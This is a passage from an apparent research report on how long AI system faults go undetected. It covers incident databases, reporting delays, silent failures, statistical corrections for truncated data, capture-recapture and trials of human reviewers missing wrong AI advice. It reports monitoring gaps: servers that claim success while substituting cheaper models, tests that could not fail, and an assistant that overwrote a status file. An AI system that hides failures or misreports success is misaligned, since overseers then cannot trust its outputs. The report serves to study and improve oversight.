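The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit articles for human editors to review. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues report that the database held 1,460 incidents in 2026. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

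The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. The monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then pick out the groups that describe an AI incident or a hazard, which is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote.

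The monitor can count one incident several times. Its software works in four-day windows, so it may treat an article published a month later as a new event. The AI Incident Database tells its editors to check for this mistake.

Both databases omit far more harms than they duplicate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a harm must pass to be included. It has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining harms passed each step, only one in 64 would be included. Sudden, dramatic harms to people in English-speaking countries are the most likely to be included. As an opposite example, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces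 it, without anyone having identified the problem. OxRec's swapped formulas could easily have gone unidentified too.

Many records do not show when the harm began. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the database's date for every incident they had matched to a company, 106 more incidents appeared to follow a company's disclosure of the risk, even though the harm had started before the disclosure.

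Growth in use and in reporting can also push up the count, and the effects multiply:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to cover each harm, the count quadruples even though the systems are no more dangerous.

### What a delay of 170 days measures

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) examined 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved self-driving or partly automated vehicles. The incidents dated from July 2014 to February 2025, and the database linked them to 565 press reports. The mean delay from incident to report was 170 days.

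A few very late reports account for much of that average. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve, which suits data with mostly small values and a few very large ones. Its parameters, 2.84 and 2.59, imply a median delay of about 17 days (e^2.84), with one report in ten taking more than 15 months.

The paper does not make clear whether the delay covers only the first report of each incident or all 565 reports. If it covers all of them, an article that looks back at a crash two years later adds a two-year delay, even if newspapers covered the crash the same day. Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years, which lowers the average. The delay differs from detection lag because the people in a crash know about it immediately, and the company usually learns of it soon afterwards.

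The same paper covers 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. After 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days. Incidents from before 2019 often took several years to be reported. Journalists may well have become quicker to notice deepfakes, but recent incidents have also had less time to be discovered late.

### Correcting for reports still to come

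Because of these delays, the latest months in a database always look too quiet. Public health agencies have the same problem with disease reports and correct for it with nowcasting, which estimates how many recent cases have yet to arrive:

estimated final count = count so far ÷ share of cases usually reported by now

Suppose a database usually receives only 20% of a month's incidents by the end of that month. If it has three incidents for the current month, the estimated total is 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15. A month later, when perhaps 60% have usually arrived, the analyst divides the updated count by 0.6 instead.

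Abraham and colleagues applied this correction to the last six months of vehicle incidents and the last four months of deepfake incidents, multiplying the most recent deepfake count by as much as five. Corrections this large are risky when counts are small. The vehicle data contain no incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in one month. A multiplier of five leaves a count of zero unchanged but turns one incident into five, so a single article can make a quiet month look like a surge.

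The six-month window may also be too short. Abraham and colleagues chose it to cover 95% of the delays they observed, but their fitted curve implies that only about 82% of reports arrive within six months. Mengesha and colleagues' simpler solution for regular comparisons is to leave out the latest three months. Neither approach accounts for incidents that nobody reports.

California's records suggest that unreported incidents are a bigger problem than slow reporting. Companies testing self-driving vehicles on the state's public roads must report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the press-based series from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the press series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the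 correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

They also used fixed rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. (The paper gives the period as 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so the exact figures may need correcting.)

In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise reportedly dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company suspended its service. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but measured risk in the press-based data rose slightly over the next six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute that rise to a surge in coverage.

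Some of the mismatch comes from differences in scope rather than reporting. The press series includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Tesla cars that a human driver was supposed to supervise, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. Still, the state received 793 collision reports, while the press-based database has 75 vehicle incidents from all locations over more than a decade. Most collisions evidently never reached the database, so adjusting for delay would not add them.

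### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to find out whether AI is becoming more harmful or just more common. They start with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and what period it covers. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends.

The framework labels a trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls. If exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it falls too. Official statistics are the framework's preferred source, and it uses incident databases mainly to set a minimum estimate of harm.

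| Harm | Change in harm | Change in exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crashes of self-driving vehicles, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 reported incidents | 57 to 187 million miles | Mitigating |
| Chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage suicide or self-harm in the US, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 to 4 million conversations | 4 to 12 million conversations on the subject | Mitigating |
| Data breaches at large financial firms from AI-enabled attacks | Unclear | Unknown | Unclassifiable |
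| Wrongful US arrests after facial-recognition errors | A few documented cases a year | Rising at an unknown rate | Unclassifiable |
| US losses to deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

Vehicle incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Federal rules require companies to report these crashes, so the harm figures are fairly reliable, although Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate the mileage for 2025. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in both estimates gave a 91% chance that "mitigating" was the right label.

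The chatbot result is much less certain, at 59%. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figures on how often its users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond, and assumed they applied to other companies' chatbots. The incident database would have been a poor alternative source. Its matching entries implied two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because some 2025 entries covered whole patterns of behaviour instead of single events.

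Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify a trend when the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, when experts cannot agree on a range, or when they cannot reliably tell the two trends apart. They do not classify cyberattacks because attackers do not announce their attempts, so nobody knows how many there are. They do not classify scams because most victims do not report them. By one estimate, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation.

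Wrongful arrest is the only one of the five that is a consequential decision by an institution, and it has some of the weakest data. Nobody systematically counts facial-recognition searches by state and local police, who carry out most of them. Civil-liberties lawyers documented two wrongful arrests a year from 2022 to 2024, but only cases that reached a court or the press could enter that count. If a wrongful arrest typically takes two years to come to light, the count for the most recent year will also be less complete than earlier ones, making the trend look better than it is.

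### Faults that set off no alarm

Engineers who run a system can often detect its errors without relying on news reports, but their monitoring misses some. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that run language models, divides these faults into loud and silent. A loud fault crashes a program or returns an error code. In a silent fault, the server reports success but drops part of the conversation or substitutes a cheaper model. Silent faults are therefore under-represented in engineers' records too.

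In *Evaluation Blindness* (August 2026), Bajaj sorted 36 public AI failures by type and estimated how long each took to detect. Bajaj labelled 19 of them (53%) silent, meaning no monitoring alert went off and someone found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Type of failure | Cases | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as a server running out of memory | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
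| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Unannounced change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation of the system itself | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
| All | 36 | 53% | 72 hours |

A server that runs out of memory produces errors within seconds, but a faulty evaluation produces reassuring scores that give the people who would normally investigate no reason to do so. In March 2023, for example, it took about a week for posts on developer forums to reveal that GPT-4 was following instructions differently.

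The numbers are less reliable. The median for infrastructure failures comes from four cases and the median for evaluation failures from five, all of which count as silent by definition. A second engineer checked the type of failure for 20 cases and agreed every time, but did not check the detection times. Bajaj took the cases from court papers, regulatory filings, press reports and companies' own accounts, so faults that an operator quietly fixed are mostly missing.

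The paper's labels also conflict with its detection times. It defines "silent" faults as ones that take weeks or months to discover, but if more than half of the cases took that long, the overall median could not be three days. The median also doesn't show how long the worst delays are. One of Bajaj's sources is the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. Horizon was in use from 1999, and its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices.

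Wu had better access to the facts, and the June 2026 study fully reviews 22 silent failures over eight weeks in the personal-assistant system described earlier. The system had 4,286 automated tests, most of which kept passing while it failed. Wu later found that 67 of its other checks had been running empty code, so they could not fail. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, with reactions as simple as "this digest looks shallow".

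The shortest failure lasted 13 hours. The assistant had inadvertently saved notes in a file that controlled the system's status messages. It then answered every message with a code that the software deleted before delivery, so the user received nothing. The longest failure, a failing backup to an external disk, lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking access to the disk and also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned blank results that looked normal. Wu elsewhere calls this episode a "60-day investigation", so Wu must have known about the problem for at least part of that time, and that part is correction lag.

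The 70% figure comes from one unusually attentive operator, and Wu included only failures that the automated tests had missed. Wu and an AI assistant classified the failures without an independent check. The system had been running only since March 2026, so no failure could have lasted much more than three months. The study also omits faults that were still undetected when it ended.

### Why institutions take so much longer

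These limits explain some of the gap between detection in weeks and detection in years, but probably not all of it. Wu was the assistant's user, so bad answers went to someone who could recognize them and was annoyed by them. Wu also noticed when messages were missing, because they normally arrived every day. Clinicians using the Epic sepsis model had no such reason to expect an alert.

Institutions usually split these roles among several people. A probation officer reads the OxRec score, the offender bears the consequences, and a developer elsewhere maintains the formulas. Wu could check the news to see whether Hugging Face was in crisis, but neither the officer nor the offender can check a score as easily.

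Wu estimates that silent failures took ten to a hundred times longer to detect than to repair. Engineers rarely argue about whether a blank message is a fault, and Wu could order a repair without persuading anyone, whereas claimants in Michigan and Australia had to persuade officials first.

Better records would let researchers test this explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework for investigating the causes of failures in AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Wu would have every incident report also state how long the failure went undetected and who noticed it. If benefits agencies and hospitals recorded the same information, researchers could check whether errors last longer when the person reading the output is not the person it harms.

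## Estimating the lag when undetected errors are missing from the data

Better records would still be right-truncated, because they would include only the faults that someone has found. Their average lag would be shorter than the true average, sometimes several times shorter. AIDS researchers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they often learned of an infection only after the patient fell ill. Their methods can also remove part of the bias for hidden faults, but estimating the longest lags requires information from outside the record.

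### Censored and truncated data

A censored case is one that researchers know about but have not yet seen end, such as the 860 AI devices with no recall in the study by Ren and colleagues.

A truncated case never enters the data. *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) explains that right truncation usually arises when researchers learn about a person at the second of two events, then look back to find out when the first one happened. Institutions do the same with faults when they discover one and then work out when it began. Undiscovered faults are missing from the log, and nobody knows how many there are.

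An agency can have both censored and truncated data about the same software. It knows all its systems, so if one has no known fault, the time from launch to first discovery is censored. But detection lag starts with the first wrong decision, which nobody can date for an undiscovered fault. Wu describes the lags in the personal-assistant study as right-censored, but they were truncated in the sense used here, because Wu had no list of the failures still under way.

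A simple example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose many faults all begin on the same day, and a hidden fault is equally likely to come to light on any day, however old it is. If the true mean lag is five years, the share found after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/5). After three years that is 45%, and the mean lag of those faults is

5 − 3 × 0.549/0.451 ≈ 1.35 years

| Years since the faults began | Share found | Mean lag of the faults found |
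|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 45% | 1.35 years |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 98% | 4.6 years |

Collecting more faults does not remove the bias from missing the undetected ones. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, simulated drug reactions of which no more than a quarter could have appeared by the time of the analysis. When they ignored the reactions that had not yet appeared, their estimate of how fast reactions occur was about eleven times too high, both with 100 reports and with 500.

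An analyst also cannot simply infer the true mean of five years from the observed mean of 1.35. After three years, a true mean of two years would give an observed mean of 1.14 years, and a true mean of fifty years would give 1.49. With a hundred known faults, chance alone would typically shift the observed mean by about 0.09 years, so the analyst could not reliably tell a true mean of five years from one of fifty.

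### Survival curves and counting backwards

The standard tool for censored data is the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which shows the share of cases that have lasted a given time without the event. Suppose an agency runs ten systems and discovers a fault in one of them after a year. The share with no known fault is then 9/10. Two other systems have run for only 18 months, so they leave the calculation at that point. After two years the agency discovers a fault in one of the seven remaining systems, and the share with no known fault falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. Simply subtracting the two faulty systems from the original ten would give 80%, but that assumes the two newer systems will complete their second year without a discovery.

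Like the recall model described earlier, this curve measures the time from launch to discovery. To estimate detection lag, the agency needs a method for truncated data.

Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, developed a method for estimating the time from infection to AIDS in people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. The transfusion date gave the infection date, but the data covered only patients who had already developed AIDS. Nobody knew how many others carried the virus.

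They solved this by running time backwards. An ordinary survival curve requires knowing, for example, what fraction of the faults still hidden after one year were found in the second, which nobody can calculate without counting the hidden faults. The backward version uses the fraction of faults found within two years that took until the second year to find, which can be calculated from faults already in the log.

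Suppose the agency analyses a log of 120 faults at the end of 2025, and each fault began at the start of a year.

| Fault began in | Found in first year | Found in second year | Found in third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | Too early to know |
| 2025 | 20 | Too early to know | Too early to know |

The backward count estimates that one-third of the faults found within three years came to light in their first year. Taking the share directly from the raw log would give one-half, because 60 of the 120 faults were found in their first year. The backward count starts with the longest lag. Only faults from 2023 could have taken until their third year to be found, and 20 of those 60 took that long, so two-thirds of the faults found within three years were found within two. Faults from both 2023 and 2024 could have taken until their second year. The agency found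 80 of these within two years, 40 of them in the second year, so half were found in the first. Multiplying one-half by two-thirds gives one-third.

So a third of the faults found within three years came to light in the first year, not half. But the log contains no information about faults that take longer than three years. If only 60 faults began in each year, the agency has found all of those from 2023. If 600 did, it has missed nine out of ten. The log would look the same in both cases. In symbols, with *L* as the longest lag that could appear in the data:

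P(lag ≤ *t*) = P(lag ≤ *t*, given that lag ≤ *L*) × P(lag ≤ *L*)

The backward count estimates the first term on the right. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) show in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* that the second term cancels out of the calculation, so it cannot be estimated from the data. They also warn that the estimate for the longest lags depends on the few oldest cases. In their example, only two people had a full 64 days of follow-up, so they shortened the period to 31 days.

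The usual correction is to assume that lags follow a mathematical curve, fit it to the short lags and extend it to the long ones. The result can depend heavily on the choice of curve. Leroy and colleagues tried three curves on 64 French cases of lymphoma, a blood cancer, in patients who had taken TNF blockers. The longest possible lag in the data was 529 weeks.

| Assumed curve | Mean ignoring truncation | Corrected mean | 95% confidence interval | Share of cases expected within 529 weeks |
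|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 135 weeks | 193 weeks | 150–432 | 98% |
| Log-logistic | 171 weeks | 567 weeks | 207–1.8 trillion | 76% |
| Exponential | 135 weeks | 581 weeks | 264–7,528 | 60% |

The upper limit for the log-logistic curve is about 34 billion years, which suggests that the data contain almost no information about the longest lags. The Weibull curve matched the backward count best, so Leroy and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice. However, that comparison covers only the first 529 weeks, and curves that agree over that period can differ greatly afterwards. The estimates also assume that doctors were as likely to report a late lymphoma as an early one.

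Growth makes truncation worse because more of the cases are recent. Seaman and colleagues studied 304 people in England who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, an average of 7.1 days after their symptoms began. Using one type of curve, they put the true mean at 19 days when they estimated the epidemic's growth from the data, and at 36 days when they used a faster rate from an earlier study. AI use is growing too, so a fault log from a period of rapid adoption would probably contain mostly recently introduced faults with short lags.

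Information from outside the dataset can improve an estimate of the lag more than fitting a more sophisticated curve to the same data. An early statistical analysis put the mean time from HIV infection to AIDS at 4.5 years. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) raised it to 8.2 years for people aged 5 to 59. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) used existing knowledge of when the city's gay men had become infected, and estimated a median of 9.8 years with less uncertainty than earlier estimates. These studies covered different groups of people, so better correction for missing cases may not explain the whole increase.

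Fault logs also miss older faults that were discovered quickly. An agency that opens its log in 2024 can include a fault from 2020 only if it stayed hidden for about four years. The transfusion data had the same gap because they left out patients diagnosed before 1982, as *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* explains. That paper is one of several with methods that correct for missing cases at both ends of the recording period. None of these methods can account for faults that nobody ever finds. If an agency replaces a faulty system without noticing the fault, that fault has no lag to estimate.

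### Estimating how many errors nobody has found

Researchers can sometimes use capture-recapture to estimate the share of errors missing from the data. Ecologists devised the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose appeals reveal 60 wrong decisions and an audit of the same period reveals 50, with 10 in both. Appeals caught 10 of the audit's 50 errors, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all errors, the total is

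60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

The two channels found 100 different errors between them, so 200 of the estimated 300 remain unseen. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a 95% range of about 150 to 450 for the total, which is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the 10 shared cases. This also makes it sensitive to clerical mistakes. If the agency had missed two of those 10 matches because the cases had different reference numbers in each channel, the estimated total would rise to 375.

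The calculation also assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that whether one finds an error doesn't affect the chance that the other finds it. The next table keeps the true total at 300 and changes only the overlap.

| How the audit chose its files | Errors in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to appeals | 10 | 300 |
| Mostly from files with a successful appeal | 25 | 120 |
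| Mostly from files without an appeal | 5 | 600 |

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show in *Recapture or Precapture?* that cases one source passes to another, which they call "precaptured", can seriously bias the estimate. An audit prompted by a run of successful appeals could easily have this problem.

Two channels can also overlap too much without any contact between them, because both find the same easy cases. Suppose 100 of the 300 errors are wrongful denials and 200 are wrongful approvals, which nobody appeals. If appeals catch 60 of the wrongful denials and an audit of denials alone catches 50, about 30 will be in both groups. The estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100, which is right for wrongful denials but misses every wrongful approval.

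If an audit samples all decisions at random, comparing its errors with those found through appeals gives a capture-recapture estimate that avoids this bias, even if some errors are more likely to be appealed than others. But an agency that has audited a random sixth of its files and found 50 errors can multiply by six to estimate a total of 300. It needs capture-recapture mainly when neither channel is a random sample.

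Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied the method to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital over six months. They found 445 cases by searching hospital records and 36 in the national database of spontaneous reports, with 27 in both. From this overlap, they estimated a total of 593 cases (95% confidence interval 485 to 702), including 139 in neither source. Only 6.1% of the estimated total had been reported to the database.

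The estimate is probably somewhat low. Just over half of the injuries in the report database were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in hospital records. If the record search was also better at finding severe cases, the two sources would overlap more than independent sources would, which would lower the estimate. Rey and colleagues argue that the sources were independent because the department that supplied the hospital data does not usually report drug reactions, but acknowledge that they cannot test this statistically with only two sources.

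A third source makes it possible to test whether the other two are independent. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, researchers estimated the number of breast cancers using tissue records, a screening programme and hospital case meetings. The three possible pairs of sources gave totals of 958, 814 and 766. The tissue records showed that the screening programme and the case meetings overlapped less than expected by chance, which had inflated that pair's estimate to 958. After merging those two sources, the researchers estimated a total of 803. They could not have detected the problem from those two sources alone.

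Complaints and staff reports often overlap too little to support any estimate. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with the hospitals' reporting systems. Reviewers found 498 cases in which medical care had injured a patient. Staff had reported 10 of these and patients or relatives 9, with one case reported by both. (The paper also gives 14 for patients, but only 9 fits its total of 18.) Capture-recapture on those two channels would give 10 × 9 ÷ 1 = 90 injuries, less than a fifth of what the reviewers found. With only one shared case, the low estimate could be due to chance, but an agency that had only complaints and staff reports would not know it was low.

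Capture-recapture estimates the number of errors, not their timing, but it can supply the total missing from the backward count. In the log of 120 faults, suppose comparing two independent channels gives an estimate of 100 faults that began in 2023. The agency has found 60 of them, so 60% come to light within three years, and the share found in the first year is one-third of 60%, or 20%. For this purpose, the agency must count separate faults in each channel rather than wrong decisions, since one fault can cause thousands of wrong decisions.

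### Dating a fault after its discovery

All these estimates of lag require the date each fault began, which an institution usually has to work out afterwards. With software, it can often replay inputs stored at the time through both the version then in use and a corrected version, and compare the results. The lag starts with the first case in which the results differ and someone relied on the wrong one.

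If the institution has 64 versions and knows that the oldest is sound and the newest is faulty, it can find the version that introduced the fault in six tests. It tests one in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. This shortcut fails if the fault came and went, for example because an outside data feed was sometimes corrupt, and the institution then has to replay the whole period.

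Testing on both old and new inputs helps find the cause of errors. If the current version and the 2023 version both handle inputs from 2023 correctly but get those from 2025 wrong, the cause is probably a change in the inputs rather than in the software.

Replay depends on records that the institution kept before it knew of any fault.

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the system received it | Staff may have corrected the person's file since, so the replay uses different facts |
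| The code, model, settings and instructions actually in use | The archived release may differ from what was running |
| Any documents or outside data the system looked up | The same input may now give a different answer |
| The original output and its date | Nobody can check that the replay reproduces what happened |
| What the official decided, and any reasons | The institution can date the first wrong output but not the first wrong decision |
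| Failed and missing runs | A blank looks like a normal result |

Wu's study has examples of the second and last problems. One component could not find a file because the live system did not store it where the programmers had assumed. It ran without its usual filter for five days, and its tests kept passing because they used the assumed location. Another job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, so it left no log to examine.

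Replaying past assessments would have worked well for OxRec's swapped formulas, because the correct scores can be calculated from the published versions. With stored answers from real assessments, the inspectors could have counted the wrong scores instead of simulating them.

Other faults are harder to replay. The Epic sepsis model has no correct formula to compare with, so a hospital would have to match old scores to diagnoses month by month to see when accuracy fell, or whether the model was ever accurate. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the institution would have to run each input repeatedly and compare error rates. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the institution can only examine stored outputs.

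Often an agency will only be able to place the lag within a range. If it keeps inputs for two years and the oldest ones already produce wrong results, the fault is at least two years old. Seaman and colleagues note that the methods for truncated data can use a lag known only to lie between two values, so the agency does not have to guess when the fault began or discard the case.

### A protocol for estimating the lag

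An institution, or a researcher with access to its records, could proceed as follows.

1. Start the lag at the first wrong decision that the fault caused. End it at the earliest dated evidence that someone able to stop or correct the system knew of the fault. If people disagree about who that was, as with Robodebt, calculate the lag both ways.
2. List every fault discovered during a fixed period, including those that staff fixed quietly, and note when the log began. List all the systems in use as well, with their launch dates and numbers of decisions, even if they have no known faults.
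3. Date each fault by replay, and give the earliest and latest possible start.
4. Count backwards to correct for truncation, and state the longest lag that could have appeared in the data.
5. Estimate the share of faults found by that age, from a random audit or from at least three overlapping channels. If neither is available, try several plausible shares.
6. Report the median lag under each share. The mean depends too much on the longest lags, which are the ones missing from the data.

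For the log of 120 faults, assuming that discoveries spread evenly over each year, the results would be:

| Share of faults found within three years | Found within one year | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 1.5 years |
| 60% | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 40% | 13% | More than 3 years |

In the last row, the median is longer than any lag in the log, so the agency can report only "more than 3 years". Many institutions will know of only three or four faults, too few to estimate any of these curves. They can still publish each fault's lag with its range, and researchers could then pool the figures from many institutions.

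## Trials and legal duties that bear on noticing and reporting errors

A fault usually enters a log because someone noticed a wrong result and told a person who could investigate. Researchers have tested both steps in controlled trials. Professionals who get wrong advice from AI often follow it, though how often varies greatly with the task and the design of the tool. Training can sharply increase how many drug reactions doctors report, at least for some months. Most new laws on AI incidents do little to encourage noticing or reporting, because their deadlines start only once someone knows of the incident.

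### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which didn't exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better than the others did, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

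*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Aneurysm-free scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
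|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The mammography figures compare how radiologists did when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. The aneurysm study includes readings without AI, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer assessments, training also seemed to protect radiology residents, though that sample was small too.

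Experience gave benefits caseworkers much less protection. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 people from Los Angeles charities that help clients apply for benefits. Each person got 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers set the number of wrong suggestions in advance, from none to 21. The next table covers the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

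| Questions | Correct answers, no chatbot | With a wrong suggestion | With a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All 35 | 38% | 19% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

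Still, the chatbots raised average accuracy on the full test from 49% to 70%. Even the worst ones, with 12 to 21 wrong suggestions, raised it to 57%. A charity that tracked only its staff's average accuracy would see an improvement and might never look for the wrong answers. The test may overstate the danger, because Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up. But more than a third of participants failed a check that they were reading the instructions closely, and caseworkers with a queue of clients may not check a chatbot's suggestions much either.

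Gosciak and colleagues suggest that quoting policy documents could help caseworkers verify an answer, but evidence from medicine suggests that citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers did not plant the system's errors. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong.

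Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have judged the sources more generously because they already found the answer convincing. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a link to a source will expose an error.

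The pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) were much harder to mislead. Eight of them reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. The AI's own mistakes may have been easier to spot than errors chosen by researchers, and seeing each case twice may have helped the pathologists.

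### Warnings, cues and Green's objection

Telling people to be careful does not work reliably. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even though they knew the system was unreliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the AI do not consistently stop people from following wrong advice and sometimes increase their trust in it.

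General training in AI is not enough to protect physicians from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

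A warning about the specific answer on screen seems to help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

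The trial presented the two cues together, so its results cannot show which one helped. The reasoning score also doesn't measure what share of the planted errors the physicians caught. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the mistake, so it may stay green if they all share a fault.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green argues that most research shows people cannot do this reliably, and that requiring a human reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers blame low-level staff when it goes wrong. Green instead proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm's use in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

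The caseworker trial supports Green's argument, since experienced staff missed errors on questions they could have answered alone. The pathologist and traffic-light studies show that oversight can work better than one might expect from Green's argument, but each tested a specific task and tool. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, and a law that only requires someone to look at the output gives them no reason to do so.

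Green is concerned with whether a reviewer protects the person whose case is on the desk. For detection lag, a much less reliable reviewer can still be useful, because a systematic fault gives many reviewers a chance to notice it. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages from an AI draft that contained an error. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he said that 75% of them missed it. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of noticing, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers does is

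1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

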